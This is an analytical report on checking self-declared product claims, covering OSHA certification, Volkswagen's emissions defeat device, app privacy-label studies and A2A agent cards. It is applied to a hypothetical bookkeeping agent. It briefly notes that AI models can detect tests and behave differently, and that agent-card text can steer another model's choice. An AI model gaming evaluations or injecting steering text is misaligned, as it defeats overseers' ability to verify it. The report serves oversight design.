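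OSHA rejected compromises for the same reason. Under one industry proposal, an independent laboratory would have tested the product and the maker would then have certified it, with no factory inspections afterwards. IFIA (2018), a federation of testing and certification companies, wrote to the US standards institute, NIST, that a laboratory that tests only what it receives cannot know whether the sample represents the rest of production or is a "golden sample", meaning a specially good unit. A register that tested whichever copy of an agent the developer supplied would have the same problem.

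### No power to recall and no money to inspect

OSHA also lacked the enforcement powers that self-declaration depends on, which would have been an objection even if European products had an excellent record. Its authority covers employers and workplaces, so it can fine an employer and order it to correct a hazard, but it cannot recall a product, ban its sale or confiscate it, as European authorities can. If a maker had falsely declared a drill safe, OSHA could have penalised the firm whose workers used it but could not have stopped the maker from selling it. Congress would have had to change the law to give OSHA these powers, and OSHA did not think the evidence justified asking it to.

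OSHA also estimated that policing self-declaration would cost about $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its existing programme and a total agency budget of about $558 million. It reached this estimate by multiplying the US population of 300 million by Dutch spending per person on market surveillance, which it put at roughly $1.20 (about $20 million for 16.5 million people). The same calculation using Finland's spending gives $180 million. OSHA called both estimates illustrative in 2008, but cited only the higher one in its decision.

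The two costs also measure different things. The $1 million covers OSHA's supervision of the laboratories, while manufacturers pay for the tests, factory inspections and use of the mark. Certification therefore moves most of the cost from taxpayers to manufacturers. OSHA could not say how much manufacturers paid in total, so certification may or may not be cheaper overall. IFIA repeated the $360 million and $1 million figures in 2018 to argue for relying on certifiers.

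### American agencies that do accept it

Several commenters pointed out that other US agencies accept self-declaration, including for cars. OSHA answered that the car safety regulator has much stronger powers, including the power to make manufacturers fix defects. It also argued that carmakers have more to lose, because a few large, well-known companies dominate the industry and recalls cost them a great deal. Many makers of electrical goods, it said, are small, foreign and hard to trace. OSHA thought self-declaration acceptable for protective gear such as helmets because a user or inspector can usually see whether the item complies, which isn't possible with the insulation inside a drill.

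Other agencies vary the procedure with the product. The Federal Communications Commission accepts declarations for some equipment and requires an accredited laboratory for other equipment, depending on the risk of interference. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires outside certification for electric toys but not for other electrical goods, although many retailers insist on it for those too. So under federal rules the same kettle may need a laboratory's approval in an office kitchen but not in a home. The Energy Star efficiency label used to rely on self-declaration, but according to IFIA it began to require outside certification after government auditors found high levels of non-compliance.

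OSHA's reasons for distinguishing these cases mostly count against self-declaration for AI agents. A register's operator can delete Larkbook's entry, but usually can't disconnect the agent from clients who already use it. Larkbook's developer, Fenwick, is a small firm, and clients can't tell from the outside whether the agent can run code.

OSHA appears to have kept its position. In January 2026, engineers on a professional mailing list discussed *Mandatory NRTL certification* (2026). NRTLs are the approved laboratories. One engineer asked whether the requirement covered every electrical product in a workplace or only those on OSHA's published list.

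### Surveys by the companies that sell certification

The certification industry has since tried to supply the missing data. In 2022 its trade association, the TIC Council, organised a test of 120 electrical products in Europe, including battery chargers, lamps, hair dryers, heaters, toasters, fans and irons. Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023) reports that 85 of them (71%) failed to meet the standards, and 28 (23%) had faults that could injure someone or damage property.

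The laboratory work seems sound. *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), by Nemko, another certification company, explains that a laboratory with no link to the TIC Council did the tests. The laboratory applied only the safety clauses of the standards, so missing postcodes cannot have inflated the result, though faulty safety warnings did count.

The sampling is harder to trust. The TIC Council initiated the study and its members, companies that sell the alternative to self-declaration, chose and bought the products. Nemko says the products were randomly selected from shops in seven countries and included both well-known and unknown brands. But a certification manager at Intertek bought 20 of the 120 products in four shops in northern Stockholm. Picking products off a shelf is not statistically random, and a specialist may unintentionally favor ones that look badly made.

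The study also had no comparison group. The buyers took only products with no sign of outside certification, so the results cannot show how many certified hair dryers would have failed the same tests. If careful makers often pay for a voluntary certificate, the sample also left out some of the best self-declared goods, which may have made self-declared goods look worse than they are. But the bias might run the other way, since BusinessEurope reports that small firms buy outside tests because they have no laboratory, while large firms do more of their own testing.

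Intertek's headline also exaggerates the trend. The 15% is an increase of 15 percentage points in products with any fault, while dangerous ones rose by six points, from 17% to 23%. In a sample of 120, a six-point rise could be chance. The 15-point rise is less likely to be chance, but it could reflect a different mix of products. The industry's accounts also differ on the starting year. Intertek gives 2017, while BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU*, from a British trade body, gives 2012. Nemko mentions a series of studies from 2012 to 2017.

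One of the earlier surveys did include certified products. Between 2014 and 2016, IFIA, which later became part of the TIC Council, surveyed small household appliances in the United States and the EU. IFIA reports safety-critical failures in 17% of the self-declared products and less than 1% of the certified ones. This is the most direct evidence for certification. But most of the self-declared products came from Europe and most of the certified ones from America, so the gap may partly reflect differences in retailers, standards and liability laws.

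OSHA's injury figures show only about a twofold gap in equipment injuries, which is weak evidence against the idea that certification alone makes a seventeenfold difference to safety. It is weak because offices and factories use different equipment from homes, and many serious faults never hurt anyone.

*Product safety baseline compliance research*, a study by the UK government's product safety office, OPSS, avoids the conflict of interest. It reports that 360 of 700 products tested between October 2021 and March 2022 met every requirement. The compliance rate was 55% for products from shops and 48% for those bought online. The 49% overall failure rate is not directly comparable with the TIC Council's 71%, because it includes labelling faults and the sample covered a broad range of goods. But it does make it less likely that certifiers simply invented the high failure rates.

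Like Toy Industries of Europe, LightingEurope (2025) represents established companies with an interest in exposing cheap competitors. It tested 15 children's night lights and LED strips from online sellers, choosing product types it considered a problem, and all 15 failed safety standards.

### Registered and unregistered lamps in Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand's scheme for household electrical equipment looks closer to an agent register. Suppliers declare that their equipment is safe, and regulators record the registrations. Each year the regulators buy products and send them to accredited laboratories. Atkins (2022) reports on 96 models from the 2019–20 programme. The regulators targeted types of equipment that were more likely to fail or whose failure would be more serious, but within those types they ignored price and brand. All 30 of the ceiling fans, wall switches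 and mechanical switches passed, and none of the 96 models had a fault in the most severe category.

The LED lamps did much worse, with 11 of 22 failing. Seven of those 11 were unregistered, including both lamps with the most serious faults. Atkins does not report how many of the 22 were registered, so we can't tell from these results whether registered lamps are safer.

| Unregistered lamps among the 22 tested | Unregistered lamps that failed | Registered lamps that failed |
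|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 of 7 (100%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| 18 | 7 of 18 (39%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

Registered lamps did better only if fewer than 14 of the 22 were unregistered. That seems likely in a market where suppliers are supposed to register, but the published results don't show whether it's true. Even if they did better, registration might not have made them safer, because suppliers that register are probably more careful in other ways. The operators of an agent register could make this comparison possible with almost no extra work by publishing how many registered and unregistered agents they tested, along with the failures.

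## How Volkswagen cars passed emissions tests and failed on the road

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and kept the exhaust clean only while the test was running. Inspectors therefore could not rely on the test to learn how the cars behaved on the road, whereas they can reasonably assume that a toy or a lamp behaves the same way at home as in the laboratory. This is the best documented case of a product that behaved differently under test, largely because Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed a detailed statement of facts with the Justice Department.

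### What Volkswagen had to declare

American emissions law combines self-declaration with government approval. Carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car, and California requires a second one from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Carmakers apply separately for each group of similar vehicles in each model year. Each application must include results from the official tests, which measure nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that contribute to asthma and other lung disease.

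The application must also describe and justify every feature that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. A feature is allowed to weaken the controls briefly to start the engine or to protect the car from damage. A feature that weakens them in normal driving without such an exception is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one.

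A Volkswagen representative signed a statement with each application declaring that, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", the emission controls would not contribute to an unreasonable risk to public health. The applications left out the software that detected the test. In an AI agent's registration, this omission would be called under-reporting, like Fenwick's failure to declare that Larkbook runs code.

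### How the software told a test from a road

In an emissions laboratory, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The EPA publishes these patterns, so Volkswagen's engineers could program the car to recognise them. Its software ran the emission controls fully when it detected a test pattern and at much lower strength the rest of the time. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, cars with the 2.0-litre engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx on the road, and those with the 3.0-litre engine up to nine times.

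The company did this because it could not build a diesel that met the new American limit and would also sell well. The larger engine, for example, cleaned its exhaust by injecting a urea solution. A car that always injected enough would have needed more frequent services and a bigger tank, which would have made the boot smaller, so the software injected less on the road.

Some engineers objected in 2006, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and not get caught. In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that the software was mistaking ordinary driving for a test and leaving the full emissions controls on for too long, which damaged the hardware. They made the software better at recognising tests. The car would now start in its road setting and switch to full controls only when it detected a test. It would also check whether the steering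 wheel was being turned, since drivers turn it on the road but not during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

### Three cars and a portable instrument

Official laboratory tests could not expose this, but researchers at West Virginia University discovered it by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the work because European scientists had found diesel cars exceeding their NOx limits on the road by an average of four to seven times.

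Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars from model years 2012 and 2013. They checked each car for fault codes and found none, then fitted instruments that sample the exhaust during driving. They drove five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car almost 4,000 km between California and Washington State. CARB tested two of the cars in its own laboratory.

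| Car | NOx on the five road routes | NOx in CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Vehicle B | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 37% of the limit |
| Vehicle C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The report's summary did not name the carmakers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two worst cars were Volkswagens.

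Several details make the result hard to dismiss. The researchers checked their portable instruments against CARB's laboratory equipment. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones, whereas the official test includes a cold start. Vehicle C mostly met the limit with the same type of urea system as Vehicle B, so the technology could work on American roads.

The researchers could still have missed the problem in the second measurement if they had chosen an easier route. Vehicle B averaged six times the emissions limit on the long drive, but it met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control at 120 km/h.

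Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three cars. They found a large gap between laboratory and road emissions but did not establish its cause. Urea systems work poorly when the exhaust is too cool, as it often is in slow traffic, so an honest manufacturer's cars could also have emitted more in town than in the laboratory. Volkswagen took advantage of this uncertainty for the next year and a half.

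### From measurement to admission

The researchers were first in contact about the project on 15 November 2012, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and a supervisor admitted to the regulators that the cars had a defeat device on 3 September 2015. The first road measurement was taken between November 2012 and March 2014, so the admission came at least about 18 months, but less than 34 months, later.

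CARB and the EPA spent most of that time asking Volkswagen for an explanation. Their questions became increasingly specific, and they ran more tests of their own. Volkswagen's staff formed a task force to respond, blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that didn't fix the real cause. The regulators made progress when they threatened not to certify the 2016 models. Managers then approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting on 19 August 2015, but an employee ignored it and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the test rollers.

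So Volkswagen's admission required the road data, a regulator that could stop future sales, and an employee who disobeyed instructions. OSHA could not stop future sales of electrical goods.

Regulators asked about the 3.0-litre engine before they tested it, so the two methods can be compared directly. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the new models until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that developed the engine, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi's staff gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. On 25 September, after the scandal broke, CARB told all manufacturers that it would start using additional tests. On 2 November CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen that it had run two of the larger models through driving patterns outside the standard test, and that both behaved like the cars already admitted to have a defeat device. The EPA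 and Canada's environment ministry found similar evidence in two other cars. Volkswagen denied the accusation that day, but Audi conceded on 19 November that one undisclosed feature was a defeat device.

Volkswagen also failed to keep its own records intact. Shortly before the company ordered staff to preserve documents, an in-house lawyer hinted to engineers that they should check what they had. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of files. The company later recovered many of them, but a technical file is useful to an inspector only if the firm preserves it, and a firm that has lied has a reason to destroy the evidence.

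### What it cost

Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Earlier settlements over the cars on the road and the environmental damage were $14.7 billion and $1 billion. Together, these came to $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars sold in the United States. The ICCT had paid the West Virginia researchers about $69,000.

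Large penalties probably deter a firm better before it first lies than afterwards. Volkswagen's task force briefed a supervisor in April 2014 on the fines the company could face per car, but the concealment continued for 16 more months. Confessing would already have been very expensive by then, so the prospect of a fine may even have encouraged managers to keep quiet.

### Whether the gap has closed

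The EPA added screening for defeat devices to its regular oversight in September 2015. As part of its settlement, Volkswagen had to test its cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

Road tests became a compulsory part of approving new models in Europe with the Euro 6d-TEMP and Euro 6d emission classes. Officials had started planning these tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, and most of its European data came from members of the European Commission working group that was planning them.

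The newest large set of measurements suggests this worked for most new cars. In *Detected or not*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 roadside readings of passenger cars, taken in Poland, Italy, the Czech Republic and Switzerland between 2021 and 2023. The instruments shine light through a passing car's exhaust and measure pollutants by how much light the gases absorb. In Milan, the typical diesel from the two newest classes emitted about 0.1 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel, which is too little for the instrument to distinguish from zero.

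The strength of that result depends on the instrument's sensitivity. Yang and colleagues estimated this from electric cars and petrol hybrids, which emit almost no NOx, so variation in their readings is mostly noise. The smallest amount that a single reading could reliably detect was 1.05 grams per kilogram of fuel in Milan and 3.78 in Krakow, where it was much colder. A diesel that burns 50 grams of fuel per kilometre and emits exactly the EU limit of 0.08 grams of NOx would register 1.6. A single reading could therefore identify a car well over the limit in Milan, but might not detect one at twice the limit in Krakow.

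Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, following cars on the road to sample their exhaust, and also found much less NOx from recent diesels. TU Dresden (2025), using roadside data from 2013 to 2023, credits the road tests with bringing diesel cars within the legal limits. For a long time before that, NOx emissions from new generations of diesels had risen even as the limits fell.

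However, these averages and typical values can hide car models with high emissions. The figure of 0.1 grams in Milan is the most common emission level, so a small number of very dirty cars would hardly change it. The ICCT reports that some diesels certified to the strictest standards, including some newer models, still emit two to four times the NOx limit. FIA Foundation's *Ford diesel pickup trucks are the highest NOx emitter of its kind* describes American pickups whose excess emissions were well above those of the Volkswagen cars. The foundation runs a roadside measurement programme with the ICCT and campaigns for more of this testing, but others can check its claim by measuring the emissions themselves. High emissions alone don't prove that a maker cheated, since poor design or worn parts can also cause them.

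Older cars remain the larger problem. ICCT (2025) counts 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions and 11 million with emissions so high that it considers a defeat device almost certain. Diesels built before the road tests were introduced had higher emissions in the most recent roadside campaign, in Zurich in 2023, than in the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that ageing was partly responsible, and a test before sale cannot detect the effects of ageing. The European Commission has proposed that every EU country use roadside instruments to screen at least 30% of its registered vehicles.

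### What a known test can establish

The laboratory figures for Volkswagen's cars were accurate. CARB repeated the official test on its own equipment, and both cars passed easily. A stricter certification system that used the same test would also have passed them. OSHA and the certification industry mostly argued about who should do the testing, but in this case it mattered more that the test was public and always the same. Passing showed only how a car behaved during the test, so Volkswagen's declaration could not be better evidence of how it behaved on the road than the test result was.

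The factory inspections that OSHA values would not have caught the cheating either, because every Volkswagen behaved during the test like a "golden sample", a unit specially prepared to pass.

Changing the test is a better defence, but software might learn to detect the new test too, even one that measures a car through instruments attached to its exhaust. Roadside instruments are harder to cheat because they give the car no signal that it is being measured. For an agent register, the equivalent would be to send Larkbook invoices through an ordinary client account, without announcing the test or reusing published examples. This matters even if Fenwick is honest, because some AI models can detect a test without being programmed to.

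The researchers had advantages that a register's operator may lack. NOx is a physical quantity with a legal limit in grams, so two laboratories can compare results without agreeing on what "clean" means. A second measurement was inexpensive, and anyone could get a Volkswagen and drive it up a mountain without asking the company. A client can similarly test Larkbook's accuracy by counting its mistakes. But Larkbook runs on Fenwick's computers, so Fenwick can see which account is sending the work, refuse to serve it, or change the agent before the second test. A hidden ability is even harder to check, because an agent that can run code but isn't doing so produces nothing that an outsider could measure.

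## How accurate developers' own privacy labels are in app stores

Mobile apps are the closest software precedent for an agent register. A developer who submits an app to Apple's or Google's store fills in a form about what the app does with personal data, and the store publishes the answers as a "privacy label". Apps look better if they collect less data, so developers are tempted to leave things out, as Fenwick might leave code-running off Larkbook's entry. The labels therefore provide evidence on under-reporting, which tests of toys and lamps could not. Outsiders can also run an app on their own phone and record what it sends.

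### What the stores ask and check

Apple introduced its privacy labels in December 2020. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* requires developers to identify all the data they or their partners collect, and to update their answers when their practices change. Partners matter because most apps contain software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code from other companies that shows adverts, measures usage or handles payments. "Collecting" means sending data off the phone and keeping it longer than the immediate task needs. The form covers 32 kinds of data and six purposes.

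Google's version, the Data safety section, became compulsory in July 2022. Its exceptions are generous enough that a label can follow the rules and still mislead readers. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) explain in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* that developers need not list data as shared if it goes to a company that processes it on their behalf, or if the user has agreed to the transfer after a prominent notice.

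Apple has stated that it does not verify developers' privacy labels, according to *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022). Google reviews the privacy form when it reviews the app, but holds the developer "alone" responsible for the form's accuracy because, it says, only the developer has all the necessary information.

### Labels compared with what apps send

Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, planted recognisable values on an iPhone, such as a random device name, and searched the traffic of 1,687 popular apps for them. They opened each app for one minute and touched nothing. Even so, 276 apps sent something that was missing from their label. That is 16% of the sample, but 641 apps had no label yet, so it is about 27% of those that had one. Many of the breaches were minor, since the item that apps sent most often was the version of the operating system.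 More seriously, 70 apps sent the identifier that advertisers use to follow people between apps without declaring it. (The phone had replaced the identifier with zeros, so the tracking would have failed.)

Xiao and colleagues ran 5,102 iPhone apps automatically for three minutes each and found faulty labels on 3,423 of them (67%). Of the tested apps, 3,281 sent data that the label did not mention, 1,628 had a wrong purpose on the label, and 677 had only some of the true purposes. In 347 cases the developer had declared "app functionality" as the purpose of data that apparently served advertising. The researchers favoured apps that used sensitive phone functions or whose label disagreed with their privacy policy, so the 67% is not a rate for the whole store. But their tool also missed many breaches. Students who explored 81 apps by hand found breaches in 64, while the automatic test flagged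 only 49.

Arkalakis and colleagues tested nearly 5,000 free Android apps several times over a year and found discrepancies in 81%. That figure is probably too high, because they counted data as collected whenever an app read it, whereas Google asks only about data that leaves the phone. They also found that 44% of apps shared undeclared data. This figure is a better guide because they measured it from network traffic, although some of that sharing may fall under Google's exceptions.

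In the newest traffic test, *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) studied apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. They built a Bluetooth device that operates the headset like a mouse and keyboard, and used it to explore 324 apps for up to 20 minutes each. Of the 247 apps that sent any data, 188 (76%) did so without proper disclosure in the label, the privacy policy or the privacy manifest, a machine-readable declaration that Apple has required inside apps since May 2024.

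| Study | Apps | Length of test | Apps with a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 popular iPhone apps | 1 minute, untouched | 16%, or about 27% of labelled apps |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 iPhone apps, partly targeted | 3 minutes | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | About 4,000 free Android apps in the last round | 5 minutes | 81%, or 44% for sharing alone |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro apps | Up to 20 minutes | 58%, counting all three documents |

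We can't tell from these rates whether labels have become more or less accurate, because the tests differ too much. How researchers use the apps makes a large difference by itself. On 50 apps, Xiong and colleagues recorded 1,276 distinct requests when they explored the apps and 405 when they left them idle for the same length of time. A one-minute test of untouched apps must miss many requests. A cautious reading is that at least a quarter of labelled apps send data their developers have not declared, and the true share may well be above half.

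In the Vision Pro test, 1,127 of the 1,785 label faults (63%) were omissions, where the label did not mention the data. The other 658 contradicted an explicit statement that the app did not collect the data, and they came from only 64 apps. Apps contradicted their privacy policies less often, with 29 cases compared with 1,222 omissions. A contradiction is stronger evidence of carelessness or deceit because the developer considered the question and gave the wrong answer, while a developer who omits an item may never have thought about it.

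### Labels compared with privacy policies

Comparing the label with the developer's own privacy policy is easier, but it can only show that the two documents disagree. *See No Evil* (Stopper and Caltrider, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for online privacy, made this comparison for the top 20 paid and top 20 free apps on Google Play. It reports discrepancies in nearly 80% of the 40 apps, including major ones in 16. Google told The Record that the researchers had confused company-wide policies with labels for individual apps.

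Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026) partly tested this objection in *PrivPRISM*. They found that the label and policy disagreed for 53% of 7,770 popular Android games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. On average, a game's label listed only 24% of the kinds of data that its policy said the developer collected, while the policy covered 82% of what was on the label. Because many developers use one policy for several games, the researchers also compared each shared policy with the combined labels of all the games that used it. This raised the 24% by only about nine percentage points, so Google's objection explains some of the gap but not most of it.

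Privacy policies aren't a reliable standard either. Silva and colleagues found that many policies listed data that the games' code gave no sign of using, probably because developers want broad permission in case they need it later. When a label omits that data, the mistake may be in the policy.

Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, compared the privacy labels and privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps from August and September 2025 across 14 categories of data. The label and policy disagreed in about a third of comparisons, usually because the label omitted a category that the policy included. For data collection, only the label omitted the category in 24% of comparisons, and only the policy did in 9%. For data sharing, the figures were 26% and 5%.

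They also report that more than 90% of apps had at least one inconsistency, but this number is less alarming than it looks because each app was checked in 14 categories and the language model that read the policies made some mistakes. If the model misread 5% of the categories at random, 51% of perfectly consistent apps would still show at least one mismatch (1 − 0.95^14).

Agreement between an app's privacy label and its privacy policy is weak evidence that either is accurate. Xiao and colleagues sampled 3,668 apps whose label and policy matched, and 2,346 of them (64%) collected data that neither document disclosed. A register's operators would have the same problem if they checked an agent card only against the developer's own website.

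### Why developers get the form wrong

Researchers can't tell from an undeclared transmission whether the developer lied, so some asked developers directly. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) draws on 889 replies from Android developers. Of these developers, 130 had first declared that their app did not collect or share data, then changed the label to declare that it did. Of those, 74% made the change after realising that third-party code in their app was collecting data. Another 12% had not understood the process and had chosen any option that the store accepted. These figures probably make developers in general look more honest than they are, because those who had lied deliberately had little reason to correct the label or answer the researchers.

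*Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Soliman, 2026) surveyed 41 Android developers and analysed 172 online discussions. Developers were generally confident that they could recognise the data their apps collect, but unsure how to translate it into Google's categories. Some of that confidence may be misplaced, since a developer can feel sure without knowing that an SDK is collecting location data. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) summarises interviews with 12 iPhone developers, which found that they over-reported as well as under-reported. Over-reporting makes an app look worse, so it is good evidence of genuine confusion.

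Even careful developers may get bad advice from the makers of the SDKs they use. Xiao and colleagues looked for guidance from the makers of the 30 most popular SDKs on how to fill in Apple's privacy label form, and found it for 18. The guidance was incomplete, wrong or vague for 14 of the 18. The analytics company Flurry, for example, collected precise locations through 76 apps but did not advise developers to declare location data.

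Estimates of how much error comes from other companies' code vary widely. In the Vision Pro study, only 9% of the omissions from privacy policies involved data that the developer collected directly. Arkalakis and colleagues traced discrepancies to the app's own core code in 41% of cases, although their count includes data that never left the phone.

A developer may still be responsible when an app shares undeclared data through third-party code. For example, the notification service OneSignal receives extra personal information only if the developer writes code to send it. Xiao and colleagues found that a trade union's app sent members' social security numbers to OneSignal without declaring this. They also found 169 apps that passed personal data through the phone's web browser, where Apple's disclosure rules arguably do not apply.

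Accurate labels can put honest developers at a disadvantage. *Matcha* (2024) presents a tool that helped developers correct many under-reporting errors, but the corrected labels could make their apps look more invasive than competing apps with less accurate labels. Research cited in *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) found that disclosing the collection of sensitive data reduces demand for an app.

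Errors also persist. In March 2023, 3,363 of the Android apps that Arkalakis and colleagues tested had discrepancies. By June, 81 of them had become fully compliant, but 72 previously compliant apps no longer were, a net gain of only nine compliant apps in three months.

### What happened when researchers exposed false labels

Soon after Apple launched its privacy labels, a Washington Post writer tested a couple of dozen iPhone apps and found about half of the labels misleading or inaccurate, according to Cult of Mac.

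The later studies led to few visible corrections. Apple acknowledged and reproduced the Vision Pro findings. Xiong and colleagues found contact details for the developers of 119 of the 188 faulty apps, and ten replied. Two agreed to improve their disclosures, and one had already revised its label. Others argued that their existing labels were good enough. One said "Usage Data" covered a device identifier sent to an analytics company, although Apple requires developers to declare device identifiers separately.

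There is little evidence that developers are penalized for inaccurate labels. Google told Mozilla that it makes developers correct inaccurate forms and can take enforcement action against those who don't comply. According to WIRED's *You Can't Trust App Developers' Privacy Claims on Google Play*, Google did not address questions about what this action involves or how often it happens. By September 2023, 225 of the apps in the Android study had disappeared from the store. Of those, 213 (95%) had shown discrepancies in March, compared with 81% of all the apps tested. Google may have removed some of them for false declarations, but badly maintained apps also disappear for other reasons.

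Silva and colleagues say regulators' enforcement is typically reactive and depends on users' complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find false labels, because users can't see what data an app sends.

### Inherited parts, updates and hidden behaviour in agents

Fenwick would face the same difficulties with Larkbook as app developers do with their labels, and some would be worse. Fenwick rents the underlying model and may buy other components, such as a service that reads scanned invoices. If apps are a guide, many of the abilities missing from Larkbook's entry would be ones that came with these components. *Matcha* suggests that SDK makers could publish their data practices in a standard format that is added automatically to each app's label. A register could do the same with models and tools. An error in one declaration could then spread to every agent that uses the component, but testing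 the component once could also be enough to correct them all.

Apple's privacy manifests show that a standard format doesn't ensure complete or accurate disclosure. Only 84 of the 324 Vision Pro apps contained one, and only 30 of those listed the types of data the app collected. In 23 cases, the developer declared that the app did no tracking, but it sent data to known tracking companies.

Apple leaves it to developers to notice when an answer is out of date. A register could do better by suspending an entry whenever the agent's model or list of tools changes, until Fenwick confirms or corrects it. It could also require yes-or-no answers to specific questions, such as whether the agent can run code. Fenwick could then no longer leave that ability out, and a false "no" would be easier to penalise than a blank.

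Outside testers would see less of an agent than of an app. Xiao and colleagues could watch data leave the phone but could not reliably check whether companies linked it to a person's identity, because companies usually do that on their own servers. They also lost 1,230 of the 6,332 apps they had selected, which resisted the modified phones or the monitoring software and crashed during testing. Larkbook's clients would likewise see its finished entries but not necessarily the programs that produced them.

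The companies that supply the platform can see more of what an app does. Koch and colleagues point out that the iPhone's operating system detects when an app requests the advertising identifier without permission, so Apple could use these requests to check labels. The company that supplies Larkbook's code tool could record whether Larkbook uses it. A register's operators would learn more from that record than from another statement by Fenwick.

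Platforms can also make some declarations less important by restricting what software can do. The Vision Pro tracks its wearer's eyes and hands, but Apple's system processes most of this information without passing it to apps. Xiong and colleagues found 3,452 faults across the three kinds of document, and none involved raw readings from the headset's sensors. A client could similarly give Larkbook an account that can only post bookkeeping entries. This would limit the harm Larkbook could do to the client's systems if Fenwick's registry entry were wrong, though Larkbook could still run code on Fenwick's servers.

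## What AI agents declare in today's registries and how much of it is checked

Developers write agent cards largely for other AI systems, whereas they write privacy labels for people deciding whether to install an app. An AI system may read a card and hand over work without asking anyone, so a false statement on the card can lead to a bad decision before a person has a chance to notice it.

### How one agent hires another

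Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how one agent hires another. For example, a company's general-purpose assistant might need another agent to enter a month's invoices into the accounts.

1. A user gives the assistant the task and the web addresses of one or more providers. The protocol does not fix where the addresses come from, so a registry can supply them or the company can enter them by hand.
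2. The assistant downloads each provider's agent card from a standard location on the provider's website.
3. It copies the card's text into its language model's context window, which is the text the model works from.
4. The model compares the cards with the task and chooses an agent.
5. The assistant sends the task to the address on the chosen card and returns the result to the user.

Version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for a card, eight of them required. A shortened card for Larkbook, with the eight required fields and an optional signature, might look like this.

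```
name:                 Larkbook
description:          Bookkeeping agent. Gets 99% of entries correct.
version:              2.1
supportedInterfaces:  https://agent.fenwick.example
capabilities:         streaming: no
defaultInputModes:    PDF, CSV
defaultOutputModes:   CSV
skills:               Match invoices to payments, in any currency
signatures:           (signed with Fenwick's key)
```

The field called "capabilities" covers technical features of the connection. What Larkbook can do for a client appears only in the description and the skills, which are both free text. No field holds test results. There is also no field for whether the agent can run code, so a card that omits this is still valid. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the specification gives no guidance on judging whether a card is trustworthy, beyond checking its format.

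Fenwick signs the card by running its text through a calculation that uses a secret key. Anyone can use Fenwick's public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text.

| What happens | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| A stranger changes "99%" to "60%" | Fails |
| Fenwick writes "100%" without testing and signs the new card | Passes |
| Fenwick swaps the underlying model and leaves the card alone | Passes |
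| Fenwick never mentions that Larkbook runs code | Passes |

The signature therefore protects Fenwick from impostors and vandals, but does little to protect clients from Fenwick.

A card's wording matters more than an advertisement's because of the third and fourth steps. Language models do not reliably separate information from instructions, so a sentence that looks like a description can also influence the choice of agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort such manipulation into three broad groups: text that biases the selection, text that misrepresents what the agent does, and tricks for getting past automated checks.

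### What the public cards contain

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested a card from 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. This search would miss cards that companies use only internally, but the public part of the system is evidently still small.

*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue run by APIs.io, lists 421 providers that advertise 2,667 skills. APIs.io reports that only 258 of the cards follow the official format, but that figure is doubtful because it treats the field name "supportedInterfaces" as a mistake, while Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list it as required. Both claim to apply version 1.0 of the protocol, so the people who check cards don't yet agree on what a valid one looks like.

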